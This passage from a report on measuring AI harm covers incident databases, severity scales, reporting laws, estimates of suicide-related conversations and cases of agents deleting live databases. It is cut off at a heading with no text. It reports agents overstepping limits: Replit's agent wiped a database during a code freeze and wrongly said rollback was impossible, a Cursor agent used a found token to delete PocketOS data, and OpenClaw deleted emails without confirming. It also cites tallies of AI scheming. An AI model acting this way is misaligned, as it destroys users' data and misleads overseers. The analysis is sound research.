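Mengesha and colleagues estimate from usage data that relevant conversations roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. AIID entries rose sixfold, so entries per relevant conversation would have roughly doubled. More dangerous chatbots, better reporting, or both could explain that increase, but we can't determine from the database how much each contributed.

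The last factor depends on six steps. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. The chances of passing each step multiply, so if a dramatic harm has a 90% chance at each, 53% of such harms reach the database. If a slow or private harm has a 50% chance at each, only 1.6% do. The dramatic harm would then look 34 times as common even if the two happened equally often.

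Relying on reported incidents also affects whose harm we learn about. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from three databases, every case came through an intermediary such as a journalist or regulator, and none included the child's own account. Harms that build up gradually, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

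The share of incidents that gets reported can change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI produces more reports while use is also growing, which makes it look as if use were causing harm. Later, as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering the kinds of failures they once reported.

Editors' choices also affect incident counts. The AIID added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and the largest group was 22 scams and consumer frauds involving synthetic media. Atherton had been searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases that the database had missed. Nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and at least seven of those nine were about events in 2023 or 2024. Plotting entries by the date they were added would therefore show an apparent rise in Balkan fraud in 2026. The same batch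 had nine incidents involving chatbots and companions, including a teenager's fatal overdose and a chatbot that insulted a user who wanted help with code.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adjusts for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to separate changes in danger from changes in publicity. But people also search more when a product starts hurting people, so adjusting for searches could remove some of the real increase in harm.

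The OECD takes another approach and measures incidents as a share of all AI news. It reports on its website that this share has fallen, even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also tracks each theme's share of coverage. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 stories one year and 30 of 200 the next, its share drops from 20% to 15% even though the number of privacy stories rises by 50%. All these figures describe media coverage. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and account for bias in coverage.

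### Weighting incidents by severity

Some researchers weight incidents by severity, because a simple count wrongly treats a fatal overdose and an insult as equal. This requires a scale that covers very different harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, has a five-level scale much like the tracker's. Its top level includes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, and a global loss of privacy.

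Setting thresholds of a million deaths and $100 billion for the same level implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas US regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The scale probably wasn't meant to put a price on deaths, but anyone who adds up its scores is using that value.

The total also depends on how much more each level counts than the one below it, and we can't determine the right weights from the incident data. Suppose one year has 200 incidents at level 1 and one at level 4, and the next has 100 at level 1 and two at level 4. If we add the level numbers, the total falls from 204 to 108. If each level instead counts ten times as much as the one below it, so that level 1 is worth 1 and level 4 is worth 1,000, the total rises from 1,200 to 2,100.

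Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, use only the order of the severity levels, so they don't have to assume how much worse level 4 is than level 3. They measure how concentrated each kind of harm is across the levels with a variation on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and they recommend dealing with those first. But a Gini coefficient stays the same when every count doubles, so it can't show whether there is more harm than before.

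Ranking also requires people to agree on how severe each incident was. Vei and colleagues cite research which found that AIID curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the information was incomplete. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT tracker's ratings, which give each incident 30 scores, covering direct, indirect and inferred severity for each of ten types of harm. The analysis treats a 0 as no recorded severity, which might mean that there was no harm or that the article didn't mention any.

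Weighting the incidents in a database cannot recover the cases that were never recorded. If journalists report most deaths but very few minor harms, the average recorded incident will be far more severe than the average harm.

### What companies must report

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, since a company can know about harms that no journalist has heard of. The main laws requiring them are in the EU, California and New York.

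| Law | Who reports | What they report | Must reports be public? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | No | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | No | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
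| California's SB 53 | A few frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | No | Now |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few frontier AI developers | Much the same as California | No | From January 1, 2027 |

Article 55 reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 73 reports go to national authorities. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, gives the deadlines as two to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Commission had planned for Article 73 reporting to start in August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk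 systems. Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before those duties begin.

The AI Act defines a serious incident much as the OECD defines an incident, but with a higher bar. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A suicide could qualify under Article 55, but only if the provider learns of it and concludes that its model directly or indirectly led to it. A single suicide would probably fall outside the California and New York laws, because it isn't harm on a catastrophic scale.

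Even when an incident is dramatic, it can be unclear whether the EU AI Act requires a company to report it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI filed a serious incident report in the EU. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, thinks that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If lawyers can't agree on a break-in by AI agents, companies will probably disagree about subtler harms, and a company that reads the law broadly will report more incidents and so look more dangerous than one that reads it narrowly.

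The reports also lack a denominator, such as total use, for calculating an incident rate. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU authorities have no mandate to combine the reports or share them publicly, so outside researchers may not even learn how many there are. For automated cars, by contrast, researchers can read individual crash reports, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage.

### Whether the losses can be priced

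Insurance is an outside test of all this data, because an insurer loses money if it gets the rate wrong. At its simplest, the price of a policy starts from:

expected loss = chance of a claim × average cost of a claim

If one in 10,000 businesses that use an AI agent loses $2 million in a year, the expected loss is $200 per business. An insurer can calculate the expected loss for Waymo from claims and miles driven. For general-purpose AI, incident databases provide neither the probability of a loss nor its size. The highest 2025 count of harms involving chatbots and self-harm is 11 times the lowest, so premiums based on these counts would vary by the same factor, even if every counted case were a real harm.

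*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which proposes a way to build an AI insurance market, combines several substitutes for claims data, each with its own bias. AIID entries depend on media attention. Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how much each company spends on detecting misuse, and include harms the company prevented. The number of lawsuits depends partly on how keen lawyers are to bring them. If the counts from all these sources rise together, that is some evidence of growing harm, but publicity could also raise them all.

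It is also hard to find out how much AI incidents cost companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that companies disclose in US securities filings. When a filing didn't mention the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company hadn't disclosed the cost. Their sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

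Insurance claims would be better evidence than any of these, because insurers know how many customers they cover and for how long, and so can measure exposure. But they would only see harms that lead to a claim by or against a policyholder. A business might claim for a database its agent deleted, but someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot usually has no policy that covers this and may never sue. The existence of a policy also doesn't show that anyone knows how often the harm occurs, because insurers can limit their losses by capping what they pay.

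## Harm rates estimated from conversation logs

A harm enters an incident database only after someone notices and reports it. The company that runs an assistant can search its conversation logs for harms without waiting for a report. It also knows how many people used the assistant, so it has the denominator that the databases lack. In October 2025, OpenAI used its logs to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or an unhealthy attachment to the assistant. Outside researchers have since used those figures to make a national estimate.

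### From a taxonomy to a percentage

Estimating a rate from conversation logs takes roughly five steps.

1. Write a taxonomy that describes what to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to the signs of distress in a conversation and to the replies that OpenAI wants and doesn't want. Outside clinicians reviewed them.
2. Draw a random sample of the traffic, since nobody can read all of it.
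3. Have a language model label each conversation in the sample. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 labelled the answers. They fixed its grading instructions in advance and applied the same ones after the new model's release.
4. Check the labels against clinicians' judgement, and revise the instructions until the two mostly agree.
5. Extrapolate, by applying the share found in the sample to everyone who uses the assistant.

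OpenAI's estimates for October 2025 were:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users includes only people whose conversations contain explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes messages that merely hint at suicidal thoughts.

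OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026 but gave no new prevalence figures. If October's shares still held, about 1.35 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the counts would overstate the total.

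The percentages for messages are smaller because even a user in distress mostly writes about other things. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, a million users would send 20 million, and 2,000 of those (0.01%) would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages would come from 700 users, about three each. A developer could quote the 0.01% to make the problem look small, while a critic could quote the 630,000 people.

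None of these figures is a rate of injury. The 0.15% is the share of ChatGPT users who show a kind of distress, and some of them were probably suicidal before they first used it. Someone in that group who gets a good reply may call a friend or may still attempt suicide. The log usually ends when the person stops typing, so a developer can count people in distress and poor replies but not the injuries that followed.

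### Why rare conversations are hard to count

A classifier, the model that does the labelling, has two kinds of accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.15% of users really do show signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

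| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people it should find. It also wrongly flags 9,985 others, 1% of the much larger group it should not flag. Only about 12% of flagged users are real cases, and the share of users flagged, 1.13%, is more than seven times the true prevalence. The problem is worse for rarer signs. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, fewer than one in 100 flagged messages would be a real case at the same error rates.

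A developer that knows how accurate its classifier is can correct the raw share. If the false-flag rate is 1 minus the specificity, then:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.15%, the correct rate. But the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, so a small error in the assumed false-flag rate changes the result a lot. If the developer assumes 1% but the classifier wrongly flags 1.1% of other users, the estimate rises to 0.26%, and if it wrongly flags 0.9%, the estimate falls to 0.04%.

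OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It didn't publish its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or explain whether the 0.15% is a raw share or a corrected one. If it is the raw share, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of users, so its specificity was at least 99.85%. The same reasoning gives a specificity of at least 99.99% for messages about psychosis or mania.

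A second, more careful check after the first can make such high specificity possible. Suppose a second model reviews the 11,335 flagged users, keeps 95% of the real cases and rejects 99% of the others. That leaves about 1,280 real cases and 100 false ones, so 93% of the remaining flags are correct. This calculation assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. If both wrongly flag song lyrics or a nursing student's essay on suicide prevention, the second check removes far fewer false flags.

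Finding out how many cases the classifier misses also takes a lot of work. In the example, it missed 150 real cases among the 988,665 users it didn't flag, or one in about 6,600. Clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 unflagged users to expect to find one missed case.

### Grading the replies

After finding the people in distress, the developer must decide which of them got a poor reply. OpenAI estimated that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's guidelines than the version released in August 2025. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

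Clinicians disagree about which replies are poor. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to serious mental-health situations. These reviewers agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. Two reviewers who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

Disagreement matters more when poor replies are rare. Suppose 2% of replies are poor, and a grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. The measured failure rate would be 11.6%. If a better model then cut real failures by 65%, to 0.7%, the measured rate would fall only to 10.6%, an apparent improvement of 9%. Because false alarms hide improvement in this way, OpenAI's measured cut of at least 65% is some evidence that most of the rejected replies broke its guidelines. But OpenAI used the same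 taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may partly have learned to write replies that the grader accepts.

OpenAI also tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 conversations for each topic, chosen because they were likely to produce poor replies. The two kinds of measurement give different results for the same update.

| Topic | Poor replies on hard tests, August version | Poor replies on hard tests, October version | Cut on hard tests | Cut in real traffic |
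|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The percentages of poor replies are 100% minus the scores that OpenAI reports. For suicide, the reduction in poor replies is nearly the same on the hard tests as in ordinary use. For the other two topics, the hard tests suggest a larger reduction than people saw in ordinary use.

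Hard tests and real traffic sometimes give opposite results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares two new models with their predecessors on hard tests and in live trials that give different users different models. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the hard tests for emotional reliance (79% of replies were acceptable, compared with 81%) but clearly better in the live trial. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the mental-health tests and slightly better in live use, although OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the second result. OpenAI warned that its live measurements had "wide error bars" because poor replies were rare and the trials fairly small.

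The newest estimate is for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. OpenAI replayed earlier conversations to forecast how often the model's replies would break its policies. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a forecast of about 20 in 100,000 replies breaking the mental-health policy, down from 30 in 100,000 for GPT-5.5. The forecast for the harassment policy is 8.6 in 100,000. Live trials would need about 390,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the drop in the mental-health rate. The forecast covers what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards act, and OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

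Without a shared definition, the two sets of figures can't be combined to estimate the most useful number, the share of distressed people who get a poor reply from ChatGPT. In October, 0.01% of messages showed possible psychosis or mania, and the forecast for July is that 0.02% of replies will break the mental-health policy. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an impossible failure rate of 200%, probably because the policy covers more than psychosis and mania, including isolated delusions. The populations and labelling methods may differ too.

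Other recent publications are less useful for estimating harm rates. A December 2025 post by Anthropic describes a classifier that scans Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with helplines. Anthropic could presumably count how often the banner appears, but the post gives only test scores. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Anthropic has also studied 1.5 million Claude conversations, but for different problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on hard tests about self-harm, and OpenAI says its tests for users under 18 don't estimate how often failures occur in typical use.

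### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot AI, a smaller company, has published an audit in which clinicians read real conversations with Ash, its chatbot for mental-health support (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Simulations*). Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. Ash is meant to offer crisis help in its replies, and a separate classifier scans what users type and can show a banner with crisis resources. The classifier has two stages, like those described above. The first model flags as much as possible, and a language model then checks the flags.

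The sample contained 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. For the December half, the judge had to flag a conversation at least three times before it went to review. The psychologists found three mentions of self-injury in which the person got no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk.

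Three in 20,000 is 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those the judge flagged, which implies about 790 flagged conversations. The second figure is closer to a failure rate because it leaves out the thousands of conversations with no opportunity to fail. Finding zero cases of missed suicide risk is reassuring, but by the rule of three used for cars, it is compatible with a true rate of up to one in about 6,700 conversations. Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on failures because nobody read the conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged.

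Rare events are less of a problem for Ash than for ChatGPT. The judge flagged about 4% of Ash's conversations, which is unsurprising for a mental-health app. If 4% did involve a risk, the classifier from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would be right 79% of the time when it flagged a conversation, instead of 12%. ChatGPT is harder to monitor because so much of its use has nothing to do with mental health.

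Stamatis and colleagues contrast the real-world result with published safety tests, in which Ash gave enabling or harmful responses to between 0.4% and 11.3% of prompts about suicide and self-injury. They conclude that tests make the chatbot look much worse than it is in practice. That may well be true, but the tests and the real-world audit differed in several ways. The tests covered only Ash's conversational model, whereas real users also had the classifier and its banner. The tests also mostly measured whether the model gave information it shouldn't have, while the audit measured whether it offered crisis help.

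Their figures for general-purpose models, 29% to 54.4%, are even harder to interpret. The 54.4% is the average share of 30 suicide-related questions that GPT-5 answered directly. It directly answered all the questions that clinicians rated least risky and none of those they rated riskiest, which is arguably what it should do.

### A national estimate, and how far to trust it

Mengesha and colleagues tried to turn OpenAI's percentages into a count for the whole United States. Their question, described earlier, is how often chatbots respond badly when people in the US seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They call their question format SORT, for Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe.

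The method uses direct measurements when they are available, partial sources when they are not, and experts' guesses only when there are neither. Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement of self-harm conversations, so they combined partial sources.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many Americans use a chatbot each week. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of those users are in the US. To include other chatbots, the researchers divided the US number by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. For January 2024, that gives 140 million × 18% / 75%, or about 34 million Americans. By December 2025 the figure was about 243 million.

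They then assumed that 0.15% of those people had a relevant conversation each week, the rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in October 2025. This gives about 50,000 conversations a week in January 2024, and totals of about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

Finally, they applied an assumed share of poor replies. The share was 60% through July 2025, while GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after GPT-5 was updated.

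| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Poor replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Poor replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | almost halved |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of poor replies rose. Mengesha and colleagues label this combination "mitigating", with medium confidence. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures, they give a 59% chance that the label is right, a 10% chance that the danger per conversation was growing, and a 32% chance that the data are inconclusive.

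The weakest part of the estimate is the share of poor replies, which comes from OpenAI's hard tests. OpenAI says it chose the test conversations for their "high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses", and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. If the failure rate in ordinary conversations were a tenth as high, the estimate would fall to 240,000 poor replies in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, with the same upward trend.

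The trend is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of poor replies by multiplying conversations by a failure share, so dividing by conversations again just returns the failure share. The estimates of users, traffic and prevalence largely cancel out, affecting only how much weight each month gets. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the failure share falling from 60% to 20% to 8%.

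OpenAI's figures from real traffic support the last part of that fall, from 20% to 8%. That is a 60% cut, close to the 65% that OpenAI measured. The earlier part has less support. Clinicians who compared 630 hard replies about suicide and self-harm found that October's GPT-5 gave 52% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o. The same cut from a starting point of 60% would leave a failure share of about 29%, more than three times the 8% that Mengesha and colleagues used. They may still be right that replies improved, but the size of the improvement depends on who graded the replies.

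The estimate also relies on figures whose definitions don't quite match what it is meant to count. OpenAI's 0.15% covers people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, a narrower group than people who seek support about suicidal thoughts. A reply that falls short of OpenAI's guidelines doesn't necessarily encourage suicide or fail to discourage it. OpenAI measured the 0.15% once, but the calculation applies it to two years and every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide large differences.

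The 12 million counts a person once for every week in which they talk to a chatbot about suicide, so someone who does so every week for a year adds 52 to the total. If the same people came back every week, there would be only about 230,000 of them. The true number of people is between 230,000 and 12 million, and the weekly share alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

### Who can check the numbers

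The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could recount Waymo's crashes because the crash reports are public and Waymo discloses its miles. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its 0.15% figure in the same way. Privacy is one good reason, since OpenAI can't publish what people have told ChatGPT about wanting to die. But it could publish its sample size, its full taxonomy and the measured accuracy of its classifier without revealing anything about a user.

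Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, replaying 100,000 of its conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is useful for comparing companies, but WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and the people who shared them knew they would become public, so they are probably a poor source of private conversations about suicide. Williams and colleagues could also measure the error only because they had OpenAI's real rates, which an outside researcher wouldn't have.

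Outsiders can also use public data to check a company's labelling, for example by repeating a test Anthropic ran on WildChat. Before studying about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, Anthropic tested its definitions on WildChat and revised them until Claude's labels matched human ones more than 80% of the time. For very rare categories, however, simple agreement is almost meaningless. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a model that labels every message "no" will agree with a perfect human reader 99.99% of the time.

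Outsiders also can't tell how far the sample differs from all users. OpenAI's replay studies, for example, leave out temporary chats and everyone who doesn't let the company train on their data. People may well choose those settings when they have something painful to discuss. If a sample covers 80% of users and has a prevalence of 0.15%, while the remaining 20% have a prevalence of 0.30%, the overall figure would be 0.18%, a fifth higher than the estimate. Careful labelling within the sample would not reveal the difference.

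Surveys don't depend on the company's data. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental-health support at least once a week. That group is much larger than the one showing explicit signs of suicidal planning, so its size can't confirm the 0.15% figure, but repeating the survey would show whether exposure was growing. Surveys are less useful for judging replies, because people may not recognise a poor answer, especially one that agreed with them.

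The most direct check would be to have independent clinicians relabel a random sample of a developer's conversations, including ones its classifier did not flag, under a confidentiality agreement. Ash's users agreed to let researchers read their conversations, and an ethics board at New York University approved the study, so a workable model for consent exists. At ChatGPT's scale, the hard part is the number of conversations. At the rates in the earlier example, clinicians would have to review conversations from about 200,000 unflagged users to find 30 real cases.

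## Destructive actions by AI agents as countable failures

Conversation logs usually end before anyone can tell whether a person came to harm. An agent that deletes a company's database leaves much clearer evidence, because the server records the command and the time, and the company soon notices. The deletion is a single event with a date, like a crash. Researchers may therefore be able to get closer to a crash rate for agents than for assistants, by counting such failures per tool call or task instead of per mile.

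### Defining the event

The obvious candidate for a harm event is an irreversible action that the user did not authorise. Both conditions are necessary. Sending an email is irreversible, but the user usually wants the agent to send it. Rewriting a paragraph the user wanted to keep is unauthorised, but the user can restore the old version.

It is less obvious what counts as irreversible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares three cases in which agents deleted live databases, at SaaStr in July 2025, DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and PocketOS in April 2026. Each time, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data came back from a backup or rollback that the agent couldn't reach. Counting only permanent losses might exclude all three of these well-known cases. It makes more sense to count any destructive action that the agent couldn't undo itself, and to measure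 severity by how much the company recovered.

Authorisation can be unclear too. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, let an agent run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Grigorev admitted afterwards that he had treated Terraform's "destroy" command as something he could delegate, but he obviously didn't want to lose his database. One workable rule is to count an action as a failure if the user would have refused it after hearing what it would do.

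Evaluators must also decide where one event ends and the next begins. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting. That could count as one event or more than 200. Crash researchers can similarly count crashes or crashed vehicles, and either works if the baseline uses the same unit.

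### A million tool calls

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies build products on Claude. Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation that came before it. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, that 73% had a human involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible.

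Anthropic's sample contains about 8,000 irreversible calls. Its example is an email to a customer, which is normally what the user asked for, and Anthropic did not count how many of the calls were mistakes. The sample would contain 800 harm events if one call in 10 was a mistake, but only about one if the rate was one in 10,000.

The figures for safeguards and human involvement don't help much, because they cover all calls, not just the irreversible ones. The 73% figure for human involvement is also an upper bound, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%), although we might expect people to watch an agent more closely when more is at stake.

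Anthropic also had to judge each call by itself, because it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. It couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests. A mistaken deletion may look like ordinary housekeeping. To recognise it, a reviewer must know what the user wanted and what was on the disk, and often only the customer knows that.

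### PocketOS and Replit

PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 an agent from the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. According to Chandler, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

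Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, and the agent made the deletion through Railway's interface, so the rule as quoted didn't literally cover it. The case still fits the definition above because nobody had asked for a deletion, whereas if we counted only broken rules, we would have to argue about the wording.

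Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Railway for letting an agent delete a volume without confirmation. Railway answered that the agent had a token with full permissions and had used an old interface that lacked its usual delay on deletions. The company has since added the delay. Crane reported that after more than 30 hours of downtime, PocketOS had to restore from a three-month-old backup, which left its customers with significant gaps. Railway says it restored the data. Both accounts may be true on different days, so anyone recording the size of the loss would need to know which day to use.

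In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway and told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback later restored the data. *SNARE* (2026), a study of overeager coding agents, cites the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, which counts 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

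Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) have since tested one explanation for the deletion. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, they rebuilt the incident offline with invented data. The agent's task was to fix a bug, and a careful programmer would normally run the software's tests to check the fix. In one version, those tests used the live database and wiped it, while in a matched control they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

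This supports the claim that the shared database caused the deletion, and it shows that newer models can still make the mistake. But an agent's tests can't run on a customer's live database if Replit keeps the test and live databases separate. Any deletion rate therefore depends on the permissions, backups and defaults around the model as well as on the model itself, and the same model could have very different rates in two companies.

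### How three tallies are collected

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so the total depends partly on how much each company publishes. METR chose the 18 from its own tests because they were interesting. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and including them all would have raised the total to more than 120.

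Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looked for cases that never reach the news (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). They searched the social network X for posts that combined terms for AI with terms for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't want. They kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, so that there was a transcript to examine. They then screened the posts, scored them on a nine-point scale and removed duplicates. This left 698 incidents that scored at least 5, from more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026.

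The incident count is mostly not a measure of destruction, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues include behaviour that is only misaligned or only covert, even if no one lost anything. Dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 posts gives 0.4%, but this isn't a harm rate, because the posts were already about suspicious behaviour.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so publicity alone probably doesn't explain the rise, but growing use might. Anthropic reports that the number of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If use of agents across all companies grew about fivefold over the six months, incidents per use stayed flat.

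To find incidents to rebuild, Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the web for reports and check each one against the most detailed source available. Of 253 reports, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two contradicted their sources, including a headline that attributed the deletion of a Swedish television series to an AI agent when the broadcaster's investigation had found human error. After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained.

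| Tally | Cases | Where the cases come from | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | 44 | METR's tests, company documents | An agent knowingly overstepped |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 | Transcripts posted on X | Misaligned or covert behaviour |
| Wang and colleagues | 199 | Web searches, checked against detailed sources | An agent's own choice caused harm or helped an attacker |

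Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Most of the other 127 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. The most common real harm was data loss, with 32 cases first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. These are the closest thing to a count of deletions, but they include only what somebody chose to report.

The tallies count incidents differently. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) treats all 698 cases from Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study as a single incident. An accidental deletion harms the customer as much as a deliberate one, but METR's rule that the agent must have known it was overstepping may exclude accidents like the one at PocketOS, where the agent apparently mistook the live volume for a test one.

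### Tests that supply a denominator

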